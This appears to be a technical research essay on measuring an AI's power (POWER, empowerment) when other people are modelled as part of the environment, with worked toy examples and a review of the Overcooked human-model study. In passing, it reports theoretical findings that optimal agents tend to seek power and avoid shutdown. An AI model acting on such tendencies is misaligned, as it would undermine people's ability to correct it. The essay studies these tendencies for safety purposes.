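# Treating other people as part of the environment when measuring an AI's power

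## Power measures for a single agent, and where other people sit in them

A formal measure of power quantifies how much an agent could bring about from its current situation. AI safety researchers want such measures because an AI that gathers power may become hard to correct, and tracking its power requires defining it first. Two examples are POWER, which is the best result an agent can obtain for a goal, averaged over many possible goals, and empowerment, which is how much information an agent's actions can carry into its later observations. Both describe one agent acting on one environment. Real environments usually contain other people, and researchers commonly include them by assuming that each person follows a fixed pattern of behaviour and making that pattern part of the rule for how the environment changes.

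Suppose an AI is in a flat with two rooms, one lamp and one person. At each step the AI can switch the lamp or leave it, and it can either stay silent or ask the person to change rooms. The person moves with probability q if asked, and never moves unasked. Most people would agree that the AI has power over the lamp, because it can have the lamp on or off as it likes. It is harder to say whether getting the person to change rooms also counts as power and, if so, whether it is the same kind. If q is 1, the AI can determine which room the person is in as reliably as it can set the lamp, so someone who looked only at outcomes would see no difference in the AI's control over the two. But the person moves because they agree to, and could perhaps refuse.

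### One agent and its world

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a model of one agent choosing actions in a world of states. Its transition function gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A modeller also adds a reward function, which assigns a number to each state, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks later rewards. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from that state onward.

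The flat has this form once its states describe the person as well as the lamp. A joint state describes the people, the AI and the physical world together, and the flat has four of them (lamp on or off, person in the first room or the second). The AI has four actions. If the lamp is off and the person is in the first room, switching and asking together lead to "lamp on, second room" with probability q and to "lamp on, first room" with probability 1 − q. The person has no actions in this description. Their behaviour appears only as the number q in the transition function, which also includes the fact that the lamp works.

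A stochastic game keeps the person as an agent. It is an MDP with several agents, where the next state depends on all their actions together. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) also uses the other common name, Markov game. In the game version of the flat, the person can go or stay, and q is part of the person's policy, which could have been different. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that a stochastic game with one agent is an MDP. It also explains that the smaller model is tempting because, with several agents, each has a separate value that depends on everybody's policy, so there is no single quantity to maximise. POWER and empowerment both begin with a single agent maximising something, so a modeller who wants to apply either to the flat will usually fix the person's policy, average over their actions and work with the resulting MDP.

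### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, started from a philosophical view of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In an MDP a goal can take the form of a reward function, and the best value obtainable from a state tells how well the agent can do at that goal from there. The plainest measure of power would draw reward functions from some distribution, find the best value for each, and average the results. That average has two faults, which the definition of POWER repairs:

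POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E_R[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here E_R is the average over reward functions R, and the first term in the brackets is the best value obtainable from state s under R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent cannot control. Over an endless future, the remaining discount weights are γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which sum to γ/(1 − γ). This sum grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so without rescaling, the average tends to diverge for a very patient agent. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes the weights sum to 1, so the result is a weighted average of future reward, on the same scale as the rewards themselves.

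Suppose each joint state in the flat has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The expected maximum of n such draws is n/(n + 1). At q = 0 the person never moves, so the AI can choose only between lamp on and lamp off, and its POWER is 2/3. At q = 1 the AI can go straight to any of the four joint states and remain there, so its POWER is 4/5. An AI with no choices would have a POWER of 1/2.

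An agent's POWER depends on whether it can stay in a state as well as whether it can reach it. Turner and colleagues describe a case where the agent can stay put or step to a neighbouring state, but must return from the neighbour on the next step. Its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 2/3 towards 7/12 as γ rises, because even when the neighbour is the better state, the agent can be there only every other step. A person who leaves the room when the AI asks but comes straight back would reduce the AI's POWER in the same way.

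The figure also depends on which reward functions go into the average, and this is the easiest part of the definition for a modeller to get wrong when people are present. Turner and colleagues note that a reward distribution concentrated on one state can give that state the maximum POWER even if it is an inescapable dead end. Their theorems avoid this problem by comparing two states under every reshuffling of rewards among states. If the first state's options include a copy of the second's, the first has at least as much POWER under at least half of the reshufflings. A single figure computed from one distribution lacks this protection. If every reward function in the flat depends on the lamp alone, the person's whereabouts make no difference to any goal, and POWER is 2/3 whatever q is. The figure then leaves out the AI's hold over the person, even though what the AI can do has not changed.

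### Empowerment

Empowerment is older and comes from information theory. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, introduced it in 2005 by treating the link between an agent's actions and its later observations as a communication channel. The agent sends a signal by acting and receives one by observing. Mutual information is the number of bits that the received signal contains, on average, about the sent one. The capacity of the channel is the largest mutual information that any distribution over the sent signals can achieve, and empowerment is that capacity:

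Empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; Y), with I(A; Y) = Σ p(a) p(y | a) log₂ [p(y | a) / p(y)]

In this formula, A is the agent's action, or a sequence of n actions, and Y is what it observes afterwards. The probabilities p(y | a) come from the transition function, starting from state s, and p(y) is the average of p(y | a) over the agent's actions. The agent never has to follow the maximising distribution. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress in *Empowerment*, their introduction to the subject, that the quantity measures what the agent could do to the world and doesn't predict what it will do.

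If every action has only one outcome, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. In the flat, when q = 1, the AI can produce four joint states in one step, so its empowerment is 2 bits. When q = 0, it can produce two, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

Those figures assume that the AI observes the whole joint state. The sensor is the part of the later state that an empowerment calculation uses. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, write it as a matrix that picks out the components the agent seeks to control. With a sensor that reads only the lamp, the AI's empowerment is 1 bit at every value of q. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, who originated the measure, wanted it to depend on the sensor. *Empowerment*, their companion paper from the same year, gives the example of a neurosurgeon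 who notices that a patient can make one particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives the result, directly or indirectly, that control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. The convention makes sense for an organism choosing its next move, but it is awkward for an outsider who wants to know how much an AI can do to people, because influence that the AI does not observe is not counted.

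In experiments published in 2005, Klyubin and colleagues put an agent on an infinite grid where it can step in four directions or do nothing. In five steps it can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, about 5.93 bits, wherever it starts. Adding a box that cannot move blocks some paths and lowers empowerment near the box, to 5.86 bits at the lowest. If the agent can push the box and has a sensor that reports the box's position, empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because routes ending in the same cell can leave the box in different places. They called the box "an extra reservoir for empowerment". When they removed the box's position from the sensor, empowerment returned to 5.93 bits everywhere, although the agent could still push the box. A person who always moves on request would count in this calculation the same way as the pushable box.

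### Reachability

POWER and empowerment depend on the world only through reachability, meaning which states an agent can bring about and with what probability. For POWER, the best value under a reward function depends on which states the agent can reach, how soon, and how long it can stay in them. For empowerment, the channel consists of the probabilities with which action sequences lead to later states, as seen through the sensor. Neither formula includes how a state came about, so two worlds with the same states and transition function have the same POWER and empowerment values, even if one contains a person where the other has a motorised door.

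The two measures use reachability differently, though, which shows when the person is neither perfectly compliant nor immovable. At q = 1/2 the AI's one-step empowerment in the flat is about 1.32 bits: one bit from the lamp and 0.32 from the person, who would supply a full bit at q = 1. All four joint states are still possible, but a request no longer guarantees the outcome. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* reports a related effect in continuous worlds with several agents, where an agent has less empowerment when it deals with another whose behaviour is hard to predict, and empowerment-maximising agents avoid collisions as a result. Predictability alone does not give the AI influence, however, since the person at q = 0 is perfectly predictable and adds nothing to its empowerment.

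If q is above zero, the AI can keep asking until the person moves, then stop. For a more patient AI, this delay matters less, and the loss from it goes to zero as γ approaches 1. In that limit POWER is 4/5 for every positive q, so it is the same with a person who agrees one time in a hundred as with one who always agrees. For lower γ, POWER is between 2/3 and 4/5, and the person's reluctance lowers it only by causing delay.

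Measuring empowerment over several steps requires choosing whether the agent can adapt its later actions to earlier results, and this choice matters more with people than with lamps. Most of the work that Salge and colleagues survey is "open-loop", meaning that the agent picks its whole sequence of actions in advance. In the flat at q = 1/2, an AI that must commit to two steps in advance has at most an even chance of ending with the person in the other room, because a second request may send them back. An AI that sees the result of the first request, and repeats it only if the person stayed, succeeds three times in four. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, use the "closed-loop" form, which allows this kind of adaptation. They also count whole trajectories, whereas the 2005 definition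 counts end states, so in a deterministic world their figure is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable trajectories. Over two steps in the flat at q = 1, their definition gives 4 bits and the 2005 definition gives 2. They are measuring the human's empowerment, so they treat the robot's behaviour as part of the environment.

Turner and colleagues had criticised the end-state version of empowerment on similar grounds. It requires an arbitrary horizon n, and in one of their small example worlds the value depends on whether n is odd or even, so it never converges as n grows. In another pair of worlds, the agent has equal empowerment at every horizon, even though it can choose its intermediate and final states independently in only one of them. They concluded that POWER suits MDPs better, but allowed that a version of empowerment over trajectories might handle these cases.

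POWER has its own weakness, which Turner and colleagues describe. It assumes an agent that finds the best policy for every reward function. Some policy has the reader buying the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to conclude that the reader has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a variant that replaces the best policy with the one the agent would actually find. In their example, an agent faces five possible end states, two of which it can reach only by finding a single action out of 10^(10^10). With uniform rewards and a patient agent, standard POWER is 5/6, against 3/4 for an agent that knows about only the other three end states. A similar problem arises in conversation. If one message in a trillion would talk a person into leaving the flat, standard POWER counts that message in full, whether or not the AI has any way of finding it.

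### What the measures were made for

The people who devised these measures had other problems in mind, so none of this is a criticism of them. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted a general-purpose utility function for organisms and artificial agents. Evolution gives sparse, late feedback, mostly through death, so they proposed that creatures might do well by following a local signal that favours situations with more options. Their motivating examples are often social, such as a chimpanzee's rank in its group, or money. But their formal model has only a sensor, an actuator and "the rest of the system", so the other chimpanzees have to be part of the rest. They propose adding a predator to a maze without modelling its aims or choices, by assuming that all actions have the same effect once the agent is dead, which reduces empowerment to zero.

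Several writers had argued that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power whatever their goals, and others had dismissed this as anthropomorphism. Turner and colleagues used POWER to state the claim precisely enough to prove a version of it. They showed that in many MDPs most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and, for agents that maximise average reward, to avoid being shut down. The work is motivated by concern for people, and Turner (2022), *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, opens with scenarios in which AI systems take resources from humans. In the mathematics, though, shutdown is a terminal state, and whoever presses the button is part of the transition function, much like the ghosts in the 2019 paper's Pac-Man example. In that paper, Turner and colleagues leave open whether an agent that seeks POWER will usually take power away from others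 who share its world, and under what conditions it would.

Each definition names one agent and one environment, so a person other than the agent can only be in the environment. Shah and colleagues say that the single-agent formulation of empowerment does not carry over directly to several interacting agents, and multi-agent versions of POWER need their own definitions. A measure that keeps the single-agent form and places people in the environment may miss their strategic responses, resistance and intentions. A person responds strategically when they change how they act because of the policy the AI follows. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) describes this as making the transition function itself depend on that policy. A person resists when they refuse to do what the AI is trying to get them to do, or work against it, rather than failing to do it by chance.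 A person's intention is what they are trying to achieve by acting as they do, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues observe that goals of this kind are completely absent from empowerment.

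## Writing people into the transition function

Folding a person in, which means fixing their policy and averaging over their actions, starts from the transition function of the stochastic game. This is P(s′ | s, a_AI, a_H), the probability of the next joint state s′ when the AI takes action a_AI and the person takes action a_H in state s. Multiplying it by the person's policy, π_H(a_H | s), and summing over everything the person might do removes a_H:

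P_AI(s′ | s, a_AI) = Σ_{a_H} π_H(a_H | s) · P(s′ | s, a_AI, a_H)

The resulting induced transition function has the same form as that of any other MDP, so the formulas for POWER and empowerment apply to it unchanged. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the same sum for any number of agents, multiplying the others' policies together. Multiplying them is valid only if people choose independently given the state. Two flatmates who always move together don't, so the modeller has to average over pairs of their actions instead.

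### The calculation for the flat

The person in the flat answers a request in the same step as the AI makes it, but a policy of the form π_H(a_H | s) lets them react only to the state. One way round this is to split the step in two. The AI acts, the state records whether the AI made a request, and then the person acts. The person goes with probability q if the state records a request and stays otherwise, so their policy now depends only on the state.

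The table gives the result for all four actions when the lamp is initially off and the person is in the first room. Where a probability depends on q, the cell shows its values at q = 1, 0.5 and 0, in that order.

| AI's action | Off, first room | On, first room | Off, second room | On, second room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave lamp, stay silent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch lamp, stay silent | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
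| Leave lamp, ask | 0 / 0.5 / 1 | 0 | 1 / 0.5 / 0 | 0 |
| Switch lamp, ask | 0 | 0 / 0.5 / 1 | 0 | 1 / 0.5 / 0 |

The other three starting states give the same table with the labels exchanged. At q = 0, the two rows with a request match the two without one, so the AI's four actions have only two distinct effects.

### When the folded model is exact

Eduardo Garrido-Merchán's monograph *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* contains a proposition, "Fixed others induce a Markov decision process", which requires every other agent to follow a stationary policy, one that depends only on the current state and does not change over time. The remaining agent then faces exactly a Markov decision process (MDP) whose transition function incorporates those policies. An optimal policy in that MDP is a best response, the best the agent can do against those particular policies. POWER calculated this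 way is therefore the average, over goals, of what the AI could obtain from one fully specified person. It is correct for that person but may be wrong for anyone who behaves differently.

Other researchers state the same condition. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) calls the folded model the "averaged" MDP and notes that it is well defined only while the other agents' policies stay fixed. *Policy Evaluation and Seeking for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Best Response* (Yan, Duan and colleagues, 2020) observes that a stochastic game reduces to an MDP if only one agent is learning.

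The condition fails when the person learns. Suppose the person agrees to every request until they arrive in a room and find the lamp off, and refuses every request after that. An observer logs ten requests from an AI that sets the lamp at random. On average the person agrees to about two of them, so the observer sets q to 0.2. But the person's chance of agreeing was never 0.2, because they were certain to agree before finding the lamp off and certain to refuse afterwards. The frozen model gives a patient AI a POWER of 4/5 throughout, but the correct figure once the person starts refusing is 2/3, because the AI can no longer move them.

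As Murphy points out, the induced transition function changes over time in such cases even if the physical environment does not. According to Garrido-Merchán, when an agent learns from experience while the others are learning too, its stored experience comes from a combination of policies that no longer exists. The values it learns, like the observer's 0.2, are averages that don't correspond to any fixed game.

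Garrido-Merchán therefore distinguishes the proposition from the looser claim that an agent can treat others as part of its environment. In his terms, the proposition is an exact reduction, because a theorem translates one model into the other while preserving values and solutions. The looser claim is a structural analogy, meaning that the models share a form but the translation fails or needs an assumption that the general case violates. It holds when the others' policies are frozen but fails when everyone is learning at once. He complains that the literature often presents such analogies as true by definition.

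### Putting memory and learning into the state

The main reply to this objection is that the modeller left something out of the state. If the person's behaviour depends on the past, the state should include whatever they remember of it. Under the proposition, when the others' policies depend on history through a finite internal memory, adding that memory to the state makes the reduction exact again.

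One bit of memory is enough to model the person who stops agreeing after a dark arrival. The bit records whether such an arrival has happened, which raises the number of states in the flat from four to eight. A patient AI's POWER is now 4/5 before the bit is set and 2/3 afterwards. Unlike the model with q = 0.2, the enlarged model captures how the AI can lose its influence over the person through one careless request.

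Garrido-Merchán works through a better-known case, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players each cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If the opponent plays tit-for-tat, copying the agent's last move, the state only has to contain that move, so the agent faces an MDP with two states. At a discount rate of 0.6, the agent's best policy is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, which is worth 7.81, against 7.5 for always cooperating and 6.5 for always defecting. At 0.8, always cooperating is best, at 15 against 13.9 for alternating. Treating people as part of the environment therefore doesn't always remove their reactions. The single-agent model here still includes the opponent's retaliation, which deters an agent that is patient enough.

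The reply also covers a good deal of learning. If someone updates their behaviour by a fixed rule, the modeller can treat them as a person with memory and put their current estimates into the state. Garrido-Merchán says that modelling opponents as finite-state machines is exact only if the model includes the true opponent and the others are not learning. But since he allows for memory, learning makes the model inexact only when the model leaves it out.

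Adding a person's memory to the state can make the model much larger. If the person remembers whether the lamp was on at each of their last ten arrivals, their memory has 1,024 possible states, and the flat goes from 4 states to 4,096. If the AI can't see what the person remembers, the model also becomes a partially observable MDP, where the agent has to act on its beliefs about a hidden part of the state. A modeller who lets the AI read the person's memory anyway may overestimate its power.

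Adding states also affects POWER, because its reward functions assign rewards to states. If each of the eight states gets its own random reward, a patient AI's POWER before any bad experience is 8/9 instead of 4/5, because some goals now favour states in which the person has been let down. A modeller who only wants to capture the person's reactions should still draw rewards over the four original joint states. It is a separate question whether the state should include beliefs or consent as things an AI might have power over.

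Even an ideal memory records only what the AI has done, but people may also respond to what it would do. Suppose the AI wants the person in the second room with the lamp off. It can switch the lamp on, ask the person to move, wait until they arrive, and then switch it off. The one-bit memory does not prevent this, because the lamp was on when the person arrived. But someone who had read the AI's policy beforehand, and who dislikes sitting in the dark, would refuse to move. No record of past events could distinguish this AI from one that planned to leave the lamp on, because both would have the same history when they made the request.

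An MDP cannot represent this response, because its transition probabilities must be the same whichever policy the agent follows. Finding the best policy means comparing all policies in the same world. If the person knows the AI's policy and moves only when the AI will leave the lamp on for them, a patient AI that starts with them in the first room can hold only three of the four joint states. Its POWER is then 3/4, compared with 4/5 in the memory model.

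To include such a response, the modeller needs a rule for which policy the person adopts in response to each policy of the AI. They would still need this rule if they treated the AI's choice of policy as an opening move and recorded it in the state. Yan and colleagues study one possible rule, in which agents choose whole policies and one agent at a time switches to its best policy given what the others are doing, if doing so makes it strictly better off. The process may settle on one combination of policies or cycle among several. A different rule could produce a different figure for power, and the induced transition function contains no information about which rule is right.

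### Choosing a model of the person

Even when a fixed policy is appropriate, the modeller has to choose one. The next table applies four common choices to the flat, starting with the lamp off and the person in the first room.

| Model of the person | Behaviour in the flat | One-step empowerment | POWER of a patient AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Goes half the time, asked or not | 1 bit | 0.62 |
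| Optimal when alone | Prefers the first room, so never moves | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| Learned from data | Agreed to half of past requests, so q = 0.5 | 1.32 bits | 0.80 |
| Goal-conditioned, limited rationality | Somewhat prefers the second room, so q = 0.73 | 1.54 bits | 0.80 |

A person who acts at random is the easiest to model, since this requires no data and no theory of what people want. But the AI's requests then make no difference, so the model assumes that the AI has no power over the person. POWER is even lower than with someone who never moves, because the AI has to set the lamp without knowing which room the person will be in. A random model also undervalues anything that depends on cooperation. Garrido-Merchán gives a game in which two agents share a payoff, which is 10 if both choose the first of three actions. With a partner who chooses at random, that action is worth −3.33 on average,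 because some mismatches have large negative payoffs. The safer third action has the highest average, 1.33, although it can never yield more than 4.

A person can also be modelled as acting optimally alone, pursuing their own goal as if the AI were not there. This is reasonable for a passer-by and requires only a guess about the person's goal, but it too leaves out the AI's ability to influence people by asking. A more generous model assumes that the person chooses the best joint plan with the AI, which can overstate the AI's capability wherever it relies on help. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the risk with a small shared-payoff game in which the AI expects 8 but gets 1 because the person makes a mistake. In a competitive game, the same kind of mistake gives the AI 7 when it expected 3.

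### Learning the model from human play

Carroll and colleagues also ran an experiment, still a standard reference, on building a learned model of people into the environment. They made a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and deliver it. The players share the reward for each delivery. For each of five kitchen layouts, the researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people and trained a neural network to predict a player's next action from features of the current state. They then made the network's predicted actions part of the environment's dynamics, as described above, and trained an AI partner in the resulting single-agent environment. For comparison, they trained other partners by self-play, where an agent practises with copies of itself, or within a small population of agents.

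In simulation, they paired each partner with a second human model, trained on the half of the recordings they had held back. The self-play partners did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with this second model. The partner trained with the first human model did better with it than they did, though not as well as a partner trained with the second model itself.

Sixty people then played all five layouts, each with one type of partner. The partner trained with a human model scored higher than the others in three layouts and about the same as the best of them in the other two. The type of partner had a significant effect on reward (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01), and the human-model partner beat both self-play (p = .01) and population training (p < .01). These results exclude 41 games. In many of them, participants made no real attempt to cook and instead watched the agent or got in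 its way, perhaps to find out where it would break. When the uncooperative games were included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = .06). Excluding such games is defensible in a study of teamwork but would be a serious omission in a measure of power, because people who obstruct an AI are among those whose behaviour matters most.

The advantage was also smaller with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people adapt. In one cramped kitchen, the self-play partner kept trying to take one route to the serving counter even when someone was in the way. Participants learned to keep clear of that route, which the simulated person could not do. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they modelled the human policy as stationary, and they suggest adding memory or an explicit model of how people learn. This is a practical version of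 the state-enlargement reply.

The experiment supports using learned models over assuming that people play like the AI, but it does not show that such models are accurate enough to measure power. POWER takes the best policy for every reward function, and a search for the best policy will exploit any mistake in the human model. Carroll and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning does this when it leads an imitation model into situations its training data did not cover. They also tested a planner that searched for near-optimal plans for playing with one human model. When paired with the other human model, it often got stuck in loops and earned little or nothing, partly because both models had been made deterministic. A POWER calculation could likewise overstate an AI's influence because the human model is a poor imitation.

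Later work has kept the game and some of the models. *BCR-DRL* (2024) reuses the 2019 human models in three layouts and cites later studies as confirming that they reproduce human coordination there. In those three layouts, most of the original models had performed about as well as an average person, but they did significantly worse in the other two. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested its agents with 25 human users because people can behave unpredictably, for example by adapting to their partners. In the human study for *CooT* (2025), each participant played with seven agents in each of three layouts. This gave people more chance to carry what they learned from one partner to the next than in the 2019 study, where each person met only one type of agent.

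### Goals and limited rationality

A model learned from past behaviour can fail when someone wants something new. Goal-conditioned models address this by deriving behaviour from a goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an Overcooked example in which a person dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. An agent trained with a pool of high-scoring partners ignored this and added onions, which ruined the soup. The proposed remedy is to train the agent with partners who have a range of preferences, including ones that lower the score.

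Limited rationality enters through a rule that makes better options more likely without making them certain. Murphy describes a version in which the person maximises expected value plus α times the entropy of their policy, where entropy measures how random their choices are. He notes that equilibria built on this rule can be useful for modelling people who depart from standard game-theoretic predictions. For a choice between going and staying, the rule gives

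q = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/α))

where Δ is how much more the person values going than staying. With Δ = 1 and α = 1, q is 0.73, the value used in the table. As α approaches 0 the person always takes the better option, and as α grows they approach a coin toss. If going is worse than staying by the same amount, q falls to 0.27.

In this model, if the AI makes the second room more attractive, Δ rises and the person becomes more likely to agree, whereas a q taken from a log would stay the same. But the modeller has to know what the person wants and how consistently they act on it, and the two are hard to separate. Someone who agrees three times in four could have a mild preference that they follow fairly consistently or a strong one that they follow loosely, and the same inducement would affect them differently in each case.

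## Working out how much of the AI's measured power runs through people

The AI's empowerment in the flat is 2 bits with a person who always moves when asked and 1 bit with one who never moves. The extra bit comes from the AI's ability to get the person to move, although the result doesn't show that it is power over anyone. The same comparison with q = 0 works for other values of q and for POWER, but it takes more care when the AI's options can't be cleanly separated into those that affect the lamp and those that affect the person.

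### Empowerment at each value of q

Each of the AI's four actions combines two choices, whether to switch the lamp and whether to ask. The lamp depends only on the first choice and the person's room only on the second, so the choices act as two independent channels whose capacities add. The lamp always works, so its channel carries 1 bit. The other channel is called a Z-channel, because a request can fail but not asking always has the same result.

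Suppose the AI asks with probability p, so that the person moves with probability pq. The mutual information is the uncertainty about whether the person will move, minus what remains of it once the AI's choice is known:

I = h(pq) − p · h(q), with h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

The second term has a factor of p because the outcome is uncertain only when the AI makes a request. At q = 0.5, h(q) is 1, so the expression to maximise is h(p/2) − p. Its maximum is at p = 0.4, where the person moves one time in five, and its value there is h(0.2) − 0.4 = 0.722 − 0.4 = 0.322 bits. Adding the lamp's one bit gives the AI an empowerment of 1.32 bits.

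For any q between 0 and 1, the capacity of the request channel is log₂(1 + q(1 − q)^((1 − q)/q)). At q = 0.9 this is 0.76 bits, so a person who refuses one request in ten adds almost a quarter less than a fully compliant person would. At q = 0.01 the capacity is 0.005 bits.

Larger problems rarely have a formula like this. Salge and colleagues describe the standard numerical method, the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. It starts from any distribution that gives every action some probability, then repeatedly shifts probability towards the actions whose outcomes differ most from the average outcome.

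### The expected reward of the next state

When γ is close to 0, only the reward in the next state counts, so POWER reduces to the average of the best expected reward the AI can get there. The rewards of the four joint states are again independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

At the start, the lamp is off and the person is in the first room. The rewards are a (lamp off) and b (lamp on) for the first room, and c (lamp off) and d (lamp on) for the second. Leaving the lamp off is worth a if the AI stays silent and a + q(c − a) if it asks the person to move. Switching it on is worth b if the AI stays silent and b + q(d − b) if it asks. For each lamp setting, the AI should therefore ask only if the move would bring a higher reward. X is the value of the better option with the lamp off, and Y is the value of the better option with it on. X and Y are independent and have the same distribution,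 and the AI takes whichever is larger. If F(x) is the probability that X is at most x, the expected value of the larger one is 1 − ∫₀¹ F(x)² dx.

- At q = 0, F(x) = x, and the result is 1 − 1/3 = 0.667.
- At q = 1, F(x) = x², and the result is 1 − 1/5 = 0.80.
- At q = 0.5, F(x) is 3x²/2 for x up to 1/2 and 2x − 1/2 − x²/2 above that. The squares integrate to 9/640 and 171/640, which sum to 9/32, so the result is 23/32, or 0.719.

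The same steps for general q give

average best expected reward = 2/3 + q/12 + q²/30 + q³/60

The 2/3 comes from the lamp, and the other terms come from the person. An AI with no choices would get 1/2, so at q = 1 the AI's choices add 0.30, of which 0.133, or 44%, depends on the person. At q = 0.5 the share is 24%. For empowerment, the shares are 50% at q = 1 and 24% at q = 0.5.

A very patient AI has a POWER of 0.80 whenever q is above zero, so the person's share stays at 44%. Any estimate of how much an AI's power depends on people therefore needs to specify the time horizon.

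### A procedure for separating the person's part

Comparing with q = 0 was easy because q was the only number describing the person. In a larger model, the modeller can get the same information in two steps. First, they change the sensor to compute empowerment over the physical objects alone, over the people alone and over both. Klyubin and colleagues changed the sensor in this way when they removed the box's position from their agent's sensor. Second, the modeller removes the person's reaction to the AI by replacing the person's policy with one that gives the same action probabilities whatever the AI has just done. They then rebuild the induced transition function and repeat the calculations.

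For the flat, the results in bits are:

| Sensor | q = 1 | q = 0.5 | Reaction cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Person only | 1 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Lamp and person | 2 | 1.32 | 1 |

Both steps are necessary because the sensor determines what the AI has power over, while cutting off the reaction shows whether that power depends on someone's response. In the flat, the two results happen to agree. But suppose the AI cannot reach the lamp and has to ask the person to switch it, which they always do. With a lamp-only sensor the AI still has 1 bit, which a modeller who stopped there would count as power over an object. Cutting off the person's reaction reduces this to zero. Suppose instead that the person sits in a motorised wheelchair that the AI can drive from room to room. With a person-only sensor the AI has 1 bit, and it keeps that bit after the reaction is cut off because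 it doesn't need the person to agree.

The second step requires a replacement policy. The modeller could use what the person does when the AI leaves them alone, which in the flat means staying put, or the person's average behaviour. If the AI asks half the time and q is 1, the average-behaviour replacement moves half the time, whether or not the AI asks. Empowerment in the flat is 1 bit with either replacement, but the expected reward of the next state is 0.667 with the first and 0.617 with the second, because a person who moves at random makes it harder for the AI to reach a chosen joint state. The part of the expected reward attributed to the person is then 0.133 or 0.183. The first replacement is easier to defend if the question is what the AI gains from being able to ask, since it compares asking with not asking.

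The probabilities also have to describe what the AI causes. Salge and colleagues note that empowerment can be computed from observed data only if nothing else influences both the action and the outcome, and the outcome doesn't influence the action. Conversation logs easily violate these conditions. For example, if an AI asks people to leave only when they are already putting on their coats, the logs will show people leaving after almost every request, even though the requests had no effect. The safe method is to intervene by choosing at random when the AI asks.

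### Parts that do not add up

In the table, the lamp-only and person-only figures add up to the joint figure because the AI can switch the lamp and ask in the same step, so neither choice limits the other.

Suppose instead that the AI can do only one thing per step: switch the lamp, ask, or do nothing. With q = 1 it can bring about three joint states, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. It has 1 bit with a lamp-only sensor and 1 bit with a person-only sensor, which add up to more than its total empowerment. Cutting off the person's reaction leaves 1 bit, so the person's contribution is 0.58 bits by that method and 1 bit by the sensor method. Both results are correct. The AI can control the person's room as well as it can control the lamp, but losing the ability to move the person would reduce its empowerment by only 0.58 bits, because it could use some of those steps to control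 the lamp instead.

To get parts that sum to the total, a modeller can fix the distribution over actions, count one component first, and then count only what the other adds. If the AI takes each of the three actions equally often, the component counted first gets 0.92 bits and the second gets 0.67. The total is right, but the person's share depends on which component is counted first, and that choice is arbitrary.

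The AI's power over objects and its power over people, measured separately, can also sum to less than its power over both together. For example, the lamp could be in the first room with a motion detector, which the AI can set so that the lamp is on only when someone is in the room or only when nobody is. The person moves between the rooms at random, ignoring the AI. A sensor that reads only the lamp gives 0 bits, because the lamp is on half the time under either setting. A sensor that reads only the person also gives 0 bits, because the AI doesn't affect where they go. A sensor that reads both gives 1 bit, because the AI decides whether the lamp is on when the person is in the room. Cutting off the person's reaction to the AI changes nothing here, since they weren't reacting. An assessment that measured objects and people separately would miss this power.

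POWER has the same difficulty even in the original flat. At q = 1, the expected next reward is 0.80 with both abilities, 0.667 with either one alone and 0.50 with neither. The ability to move the person therefore adds 0.133 if the AI can already switch the lamp and 0.167 if it cannot. Publishing all four expected rewards avoids having to choose between these two figures, a choice that a single percentage would hide.

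### Other agents as interference

So far only the AI's power has been measured, but Shah and colleagues compute a power figure for every agent in a group at once. They study what behaviour emerges when agents seek empowerment. Their method also records who affects whom, which could be used to measure power over others, although they use it for something else.

They work with continuous states, such as the angle of a pendulum, and approximate how small changes in each agent's actions would alter each agent's later state. The results form a block matrix. For an AI (A) and a person (H) it has four blocks:

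| | AI's actions | Person's actions |
|---|---|---|
| AI's later state | F_AA | F_AH |
| Person's later state | F_HA | F_HH |

The diagonal blocks contain each agent's effect on itself. The other two contain the effects that agents have on each other. Each agent's sensor covers only its own state, so the AI's signal travels through F_AA, and whatever the person does arrives through F_AH as interference, like a second radio station on the same frequency. If every block is a single number, the AI's empowerment in bits is

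½ log₂(1 + F_AA² P_A / (σ² + F_AH² P_H))

where P_A and P_H limit how strongly each agent can act and σ² is the sensor's ordinary noise. With a signal strength F_AA² P_A of 3 and noise of 1, the AI has 1 bit if the person cannot affect it. If the person adds interference of 1, the AI has 0.66 bits.

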